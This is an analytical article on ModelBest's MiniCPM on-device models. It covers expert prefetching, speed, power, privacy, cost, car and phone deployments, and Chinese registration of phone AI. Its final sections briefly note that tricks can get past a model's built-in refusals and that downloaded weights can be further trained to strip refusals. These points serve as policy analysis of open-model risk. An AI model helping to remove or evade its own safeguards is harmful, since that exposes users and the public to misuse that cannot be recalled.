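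2. While it calculates one layer, the software predicts which experts the next layer will need. It can do this without a specially trained predictor because neighbouring layers receive very similar inputs, as Zhang Siwei (张思玮, 2026), in *端侧AI的普惠时代已开启*, explains.
3. A background process copies those experts from flash into memory.
4. When the calculation reaches the next layer, the model's own router makes the real choice. The software starts with the experts that have already arrived and fetches any that are missing.

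ModelBest says the prediction has more than 80% of the needed experts ready in most situations. But if a layer uses eight experts, a common number, and each is ready 80% of the time independently of the others, all eight will be ready only about 17% of the time. So it matters that the phone can start on the experts it has while it waits for the rest.

ModelBest measured these speeds, all with about 3 GB of memory:

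| Software | Phone | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Experts copied only when needed | iPhone 17 Pro Max | 3 |
| First release with LES | iPhone 17 Pro Max | 13 |
| First release with LES | iPhone 18 Pro Max | 20.5 |
| Version 2.0 | iPhone 18 Pro Max | over 30 |

The rise from 3 to 13 came partly from prediction and partly from ModelBest rearranging the experts in storage so that the phone could read each one in a single continuous run. The rise from 13 to 20.5 came from a newer phone.

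Prefetching probably can't explain the fastest speed by itself. Three billion parameters at 3.4 bits each take up about 1.3 GB. Reading all of that from flash for every token, at 30 tokens a second, would require nearly 40 GB a second, far more than phone storage can deliver, so much of what each token needs must already be in memory. Speculative decoding may also help. A small draft model suggests several tokens and the large model checks them together, so one read from flash can serve more than one token. OpenBMB offers a draft model with 0.4 billion parameters.

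ModelBest says the model runs "losslessly" on a phone. This is true of the first release only in the narrow sense that LES doesn't change the output, because the router still makes the final choice. The model has already been quantized, which is not lossless. Version 2.0, which reaches 30 tokens a second, isn't lossless even in that narrow sense, because it gives up a little more accuracy for speed. Yao called that loss almost negligible.

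The 3 GB is the most memory the model uses while running, and the phone must still have about 15 GB of free storage, as Zheng Minfang (郑敏芳) points out in more general terms in *35B开源模型流畅跑上手机，面壁智能祭出LES提速*.

Outside work supports the basic method. Helldez's open-source project *BigMoeOnEdge* runs Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from flash at 5 to 6 tokens a second on phones with 12 GB of memory, and its tests check that the output is the same as with the whole model in memory. Its model file is 21 GB, so it has to read more data for each token than ModelBest's version does. ModelBest's software is faster, but the files and phones differ, so it is hard to say by how much.

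The idea of fetching experts early isn't new either. *PreScope* (2025) describes a system for computers with limited resources that predicts which experts a model will need and schedules their loading. *ZipMoE*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes running such models on devices by compressing their parameters losslessly instead. ModelBest's claim to have the first open mixture-of-experts model that runs "losslessly and smoothly" on a device therefore depends largely on the word "smoothly".

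ModelBest tested MiniCPM-V 4.7 on 34 benchmarks and reports that it beats Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4 31B at understanding images, mathematics, reading charts and long videos. IT之家's *面壁智能发布端侧多模态大模型MiniCPM-V 4.7，3GB内存实现13+token/s解码* (2026) specifies that the overall lead over the Qwen model is in the mode that answers without long reasoning first. These are all the company's own results, and they may overstate the phone version's performance, because a model stored at 3.4 bits can score lower than the same model at full precision.

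### Power and heat

A phone can normally draw only a few watts in total, and a program drawing 20 watts would soon overheat it. Cai said that MiniCPM-V 4.7 uses about as much power as a large mobile game. Yan said that constantly moving experts between flash and memory adds about a tenth to power use.

If a demanding game draws 5 watts, a typical 19 watt-hour phone battery would last just under four hours. That is enough for someone who asks a few questions a day, but not for an assistant that watches and listens all day, which is closer to what Li and his co-founders have in mind.

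Cai hopes that better software can bring the model's power use on existing chips close to that of playing music continuously. This looks optimistic, since playing music takes perhaps half a watt, about a tenth of what the model uses now.

Heat could become a problem before the battery runs low. Phones slow their chips down when they get hot, so a speed measured in a short demonstration may not last through a long task. Zheng wrote at the launch that ModelBest still had to prove it could control power and heat during continuous use. The comparison with a mobile game doesn't show that it can, since games also make phones hot.

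### Which parts are ModelBest's own?

Several of the MiniCPM models that handle images start from another company's language model. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 used Meta's Llama 3, while MiniCPM-V 4.5 and MiniCPM-o 4.5 both used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. MiniCPM-V 4.6 combines Qwen3.5-0.8B with SigLIP2, Google's image encoder, according to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V-4.6*. The open licences allow this, and many developers do it, but much of the resulting models' knowledge and reasoning came from Alibaba or Meta.

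Comparing MiniCPM-V 4.6 with Qwen3.5-0.8B gives a rough measure of what ModelBest added. OpenBMB reports that MiniCPM-V 4.6 scored 13 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 10 and used 19 times as many tokens. On a phone, the much shorter answers may matter more than the 3 extra points.

MiniCPM-V 4.7 probably started from a Qwen model too, as the two previous numbered MiniCPM-V releases did. OpenBMB's list of its model files names no starting model, but NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* describes a model that, like MiniCPM-V 4.7, has 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters and takes images and video. The matching sizes don't prove that one was built from the other. If MiniCPM-V 4.7 did start from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ModelBest's comparison of the two shows how much it improved Alibaba's model, not that a separate model of its own outperformed it.

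The text models are better evidence of ModelBest's own ability. MiniCPM5-2B uses the Llama architecture, meaning the same layout of layers, so that existing software can run it. But OpenBMB trained the parameters itself and has published the training data.

Li's forecast doesn't depend on who trained the models. If Alibaba supplies a strong open model and ModelBest makes it run on a phone, the phone still has a strong model. LES becomes more useful if it works on other companies' models. But running a 35B model on a phone is then mainly an engineering success, and weaker evidence that ModelBest can train a better model than its rivals.

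## Privacy, delay, cost and oversight: is the device the right place?

A phone that can run a model isn't necessarily the best place to run it. ModelBest prefers the device for its privacy, speed, reliability and cost. According to IT168, Yao Yuan argues that people once wanted the same things from ordinary computing, which moved from mainframes to PCs to phones as each became powerful enough, and he expects AI to follow. But phones and cloud computing spread in the same years, and most phone apps now depend on a data centre, so this history supports a mix of device and cloud at least as well as it supports the device alone.

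### What stays private

The privacy argument for running the model on the device is that a useful assistant has to see and hear a lot, and none of it would have to reach a company's server. The owner then doesn't have to trust the company with it. An assistant that watches a car's cabin or listens to phone calls collects far more sensitive material than one that answers typed questions. Yao's simplest example is transcribing calls, which may be about family or company secrets. He also said that when a cabin camera sends its pictures to the cloud, the first thing people do is cover it with clothing.

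The founders go further in their August letter and imagine assistants whose data never leaves the device. ModelBest's own plans are less strict, and Yao said in November that the "complete path" combines device and cloud. He said only very abstract and complex reasoning goes to the cloud, after the device has removed most of the personal details, and that the device then applies the answer to the user's situation.

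Removing private details before sending a question to a cloud model works well for some questions. A phone can send a question about how a tax rule works without identifying who owes the tax. The method works badly when the difficult part of the question depends on the private details. Someone with a rare illness and a pending divorce can't leave out both and still get useful advice, and an unusual combination of details can identify a person even without a name.

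ModelBest's accident assistant also sends information out of the car. After a crash, the car's model works offline for 30 seconds to a minute, checking the vehicle's fault data and working out the time, the place, what the car hit and the condition of the people inside, partly from the cameras. The car then sends this first analysis to the driver's phone, which uses a stronger cloud model to reconstruct the accident and suggest who was at fault, according to *Beijing Youth Daily*. The driver can upload photos of both cars for a repair estimate, and ModelBest plans to send damage information directly to insurers.

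The raw cabin video can therefore stay in the car, but a description of the accident leaves it. The description may be more sensitive than the video, because it can affect who has to pay. Many drivers would welcome the help, but the letter's promise doesn't hold for this product.

Keeping data in the car doesn't keep it private from passengers. At ModelBest's seminar in April, Wang Yao (王耀) of the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers pointed out that an assistant that is too forward could reveal the owner's private life to a friend in the passenger seat, Li Wenyao reports. Xu Yingchun (许迎春) of Qualcomm wanted an assistant's record of its owner's habits to move between cars, phones and watches, which would be convenient but means copying the record off the device. Xu Mengmeng (徐萌萌) of the investment firm CICC Capital said users need to see where their data has gone and how it is used.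 For a product that combines device and cloud, showing users this would be more useful than a blanket promise of privacy.

Cloud companies can also reduce the privacy advantage of running a model on the device. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, handles requests on servers designed not to keep the data, and outside researchers can inspect the software. Users still have to trust that design. With a local model, they can at least switch off the network and see that it still works, although an app could upload a recording once they reconnect.

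### Which tasks can't wait

In June, Li Dahai compared AI assistants to cloud gaming, in which a data centre runs the game and streams the picture to the player. He said cloud gaming had never really taken off, largely because players won't accept unexpected stutter, 网易 reports. He thinks people interacting with a device need the same speed and reliability as players do, so the model should run on the device.

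The comparison with games suits live conversation better than most other requests. A game at 60 frames a second needs a new picture every 17 milliseconds. Someone waiting for a summary of a report won't notice a network delay of a tenth of a second, and may get the whole summary sooner from the cloud. At 30 tokens a second, ModelBest's best phone speed for its 35B model, a 600-token summary takes 20 seconds. A cloud model that writes 100 tokens a second would finish in about six seconds.

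Even in a car, the model can cause more delay than the network. Li Wenyao reports that ModelBest promises delays of no more than 100 milliseconds for tasks inside the car. A model running at 50 tokens a second produces five tokens in that time, which is enough to choose a command but not to reason about it. Lei Shengtao (雷升涛), ModelBest's president, said customers ask why a large model takes 0.8 seconds to recognise something that older image software recognised in 0.5.

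Lost connections are a better reason to run models on the device. Zeng Guoyang told *Beijing Youth Daily* that many new cars have replaced buttons with a screen and voice control. If those controls depend on the cloud, a driver in a tunnel or an underground garage might not be able to open a window. Either an onboard model or a physical button would solve this problem. Lost signals justify putting general intelligence in the car only if the car has tasks that are both urgent and difficult.

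ModelBest has a few examples of in-car tasks that come close to being both urgent and difficult. If a passenger complains of feeling carsick, its in-car assistant, SuperMate, opens a window and adjusts the suspension without further instructions. It can also notice a child doing something dangerous in the back seat. These tasks need a model that understands speech and scenes, but probably not one that can do most intellectual work. The most urgent difficult task in a car is driving, which a separate system handles. Li expects carmakers to keep their cockpit and self-driving teams apart for now, even if both use the same chip.

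ModelBest's examples divide fairly sensibly by urgency:

| Task | When the user needs the result | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a window or adjusting the ride | Within about a second, even in a tunnel | Car |
| Watching for a child in danger | All the time | Car |
| Guiding a driver after a crash | Within a minute, perhaps without a signal | Car |
| Finding a restaurant or checking traffic | Within seconds, using current information | Cloud |
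| Suggesting who was at fault in a crash | Minutes or hours later | Cloud, through the phone |

Li proposed a similar division for personal agents. The device would manage the agent's context, meaning the information the agent is working with, and do some of the frequent reasoning, and the cloud would do the rest.

Yao expects the division to shift. He said the device can completely take over each kind of request once on-device models are good enough for it. This is convincing for transcription, where a model only has to be accurate enough, but less so for judging fault in an accident. A better answer there could save the driver a lot of money, and the better model will usually be in the cloud.

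### Who pays for the computing?

A cloud company pays for computing every time someone uses its model, whereas another request on a phone seems to cost almost nothing because the owner has already bought the chip. By this argument, an assistant that watches and listens all day should run on the device, since it makes so many requests. The argument especially appeals to carmakers, who might otherwise pay cloud bills for as long as each car stays on the road.

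But data centres use their chips more efficiently than phones do. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. A phone does this for one person, while a data-centre chip can read them once and calculate the next token for dozens of people. Each user then pays for only a small share of the chip and its electricity.

Local use isn't free either. Suppose a phone draws 5 watts while producing 30 tokens a second. A million tokens would take about nine hours and use 46 watt-hours, which costs less than one US cent at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would also use about 2.4 full battery charges. If a replacement battery costs $80 and lasts 800 charges, that is 24 cents of wear, far more than the electricity and about three times what a million tokens of GPT-3.5-level output cost in the cloud in August 2024. The cloud comparison is rough because the 35B model is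 better than GPT-3.5. In an electric car with a 60 kilowatt-hour battery, the same million tokens would use less than 0.1% of a charge.

Phones are also becoming more expensive because memory is scarce. The market research firm IDC expects the average price to rise 16.5% in 2027, to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It expects shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, the lowest since 2012. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the 22% fall to memory costs and forecasts no recovery before 2028.

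The shortage slows the spread of phones with enough memory for large models. It also makes ModelBest's method of running a 35B model in 3 GB more valuable, because manufacturers can't cheaply add memory instead. The outlook is worse for people with the least money. Yao said a foundation had approached ModelBest about running AI in parts of Africa where people can only use phones costing around 1,000 yuan, roughly $150. Gangwar reports that IDC expects only about 180 million phones under $200 to ship in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

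The founders' claim that devices have more than ten times the cloud's computing power looks doubtful for AI. Five billion phones that each did 10 trillion calculations a second would match about 25 million of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. PCs and cars would raise the device total. But phones alone would have ten times the cloud's power only if the world's data centres had no more than 2.5 million H100s, and Nvidia has sold more than that.

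Pooling phones for one hard question would also be very slow. If twenty phones each held part of a large model, every token would have to pass through all twenty. At 30 milliseconds per step, a 1,000-token answer would take ten minutes. Chips in a data centre exchange results in microseconds.

In June, Li named chips, memory and bandwidth as the main limits on local agents. He hoped that new chips from several Chinese companies, then in trial production, would ease these limits. The chips do calculations where the data is stored, so moving data takes less time and power. Cars have more power than phones and room for extra hardware, and ModelBest and Intel offer a separate AI computer for them, though it adds to the cost.

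### Cars, phones and robots in use

Cars are ModelBest's strongest evidence that manufacturers want on-device models. The Geely Galaxy M9, on sale since September 2025, uses one for fog lights, windows and child safety. Changan Mazda began delivering the EZ-60 in October 2025 with an agent that can operate the car's on-screen menus.

ModelBest expects SuperMate to be in more than 300,000 production vehicles by the end of 2026, KrASIA reported in July. The company didn't say how many cars already had it. 300,000 vehicles would be about 1% of what China's carmakers sell in a year, and drivers may not use the assistant even if it is installed. When a reporter asked Li in June why people barely noticed on-device AI, he again said the main obstacle was fitting models to chips.

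ModelBest's role in Samsung phones is less clear. Galaxy AI, Samsung's set of AI features, uses MiniCPM on the device, and Yan names the Galaxy Z Fold8 and Fold8 Ultra as phones that use it. But Samsung also works with Google, and KrASIA noted that ModelBest's exact role had not been disclosed. The deal shows that a major manufacturer considers MiniCPM good enough for some tasks, but not how many of the phone's AI features depend on it.

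Robots are at an earlier stage. ModelBest launched its MiniCPM-Robot models in July 2026 and, at the same event, showed a guide robot, built with Leju Robotics, that answers questions and avoids obstacles entirely offline, according to Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026). A patrol system there spotted parking violations and processed sensitive data locally. This keeps the footage out of the cloud, but the system still reports the drivers. Yao said in November that robots with general-purpose models weren't ready for the mass market. He said robot companies prefer their own specialised models because general ones still don't handle new situations and long tasks well enough.

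One weakness of ModelBest's business is that Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi have relied largely on their own models. Li expects phone makers to buy more from other companies eventually, as carmakers do with self-driving technology. By his count, about 70% of that technology comes from outside suppliers. Yan points out that this requires ModelBest's models to be better than the phone makers' own.

Zeng says ModelBest has no direct Chinese competitor in on-device models for cars, because Alibaba and ByteDance mainly promote cloud systems in that market. That could mean ModelBest is ahead, or that many carmakers are content with the cloud. Li told Huang that a company working alone in an industry may be going the wrong way, and he welcomed more competition.

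### China's registration of phone AI

On 15 July 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that it had registered seven generative AI services that run on phones. They were Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI, services from Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and ByteDance's Doubao on Nubia phones. ModelBest took part as Samsung's supplier.

Yan says that reviewers examine where the training data came from, how the service protects users' privacy, and how it guards against harmful content, false rumours and infringement. A service must pass every check before it gets a registration number. On-device services are harder to review because their output needn't pass through a server. A cloud company can block a dangerous answer before it reaches the user and change its filters the same day.

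Lei's solution is "built-in safety" (内生安全). He told Yan that an on-device model must learn during its initial training what is right and what it should answer, because it can't rely on outside filters as a cloud model does. When Yan asked how ModelBest could keep improving its models quickly and still comply with the rules, Lei said the safety foundation stays stable while abilities grow gradually on top of it.

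Built-in refusals are useful, but they can't do everything a filter does. If someone finds a trick that gets past them, every phone remains vulnerable until the manufacturer updates it. Giving the same underlying model new abilities can also create new dangers. A model that can operate apps as well as answer questions may send money to the wrong person, in addition to giving bad advice.

In June, Li said people expect too much if they want an agent to need no supervision, do everything perfectly and take full responsibility. That is a sensible point about reliability, but it doesn't cover deliberate misuse. The founders don't discuss misuse or human control in their August letter either.

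### Models that nobody can recall

The registration covers finished services such as Galaxy AI, which Samsung can update or switch off. The MiniCPM files that anyone can download are harder to control. IT168 put total downloads at more than 70 million by September 2026, though one person may account for many of them. If ModelBest found a serious danger in a model, it could remove the file from its own pages, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded or make anyone install a safer version.

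A cloud company can notice that an account keeps asking for help breaking into computer systems, and close it. Nobody can do this for a model running offline on a stranger's laptop, where a criminal's requests are as private as anyone else's. Anyone with the parameters can also train the model further to remove its refusals, so built-in safety is much weaker in a downloaded model than in one on a locked phone. Open models do have one safety advantage, because outside researchers can examine them for faults.

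Rules based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, may miss small models altogether. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, training a model with 2.5 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²³ calculations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, nearly seventy times as many. Officials can also designate a model below that threshold, but only if they know about it.

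Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute slightly above the EU's threshold. If small models now match GPT-4, as Li says, then developers can reach abilities that once required enough compute to trigger the rule while staying below the threshold.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that small models are less capable than the best cloud models, so regulators should concentrate on the large ones. Small models also know fewer obscure facts, which limits the expert help they can give a criminal, at least without a search engine. If a dangerous ability appears in cloud models a year or two before it reaches phones, governments and companies have some time to prepare.

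This is a reasonable defence for a model like MiniCPM5-2B, which still fails most command-line tasks. But the harm a model can do depends on its abilities, not on how far it trails the leader. If Li is right that AGI will run on devices by 2031, and companies keep releasing on-device models openly, people will be able to download an AGI and run it where no regulator can see it.
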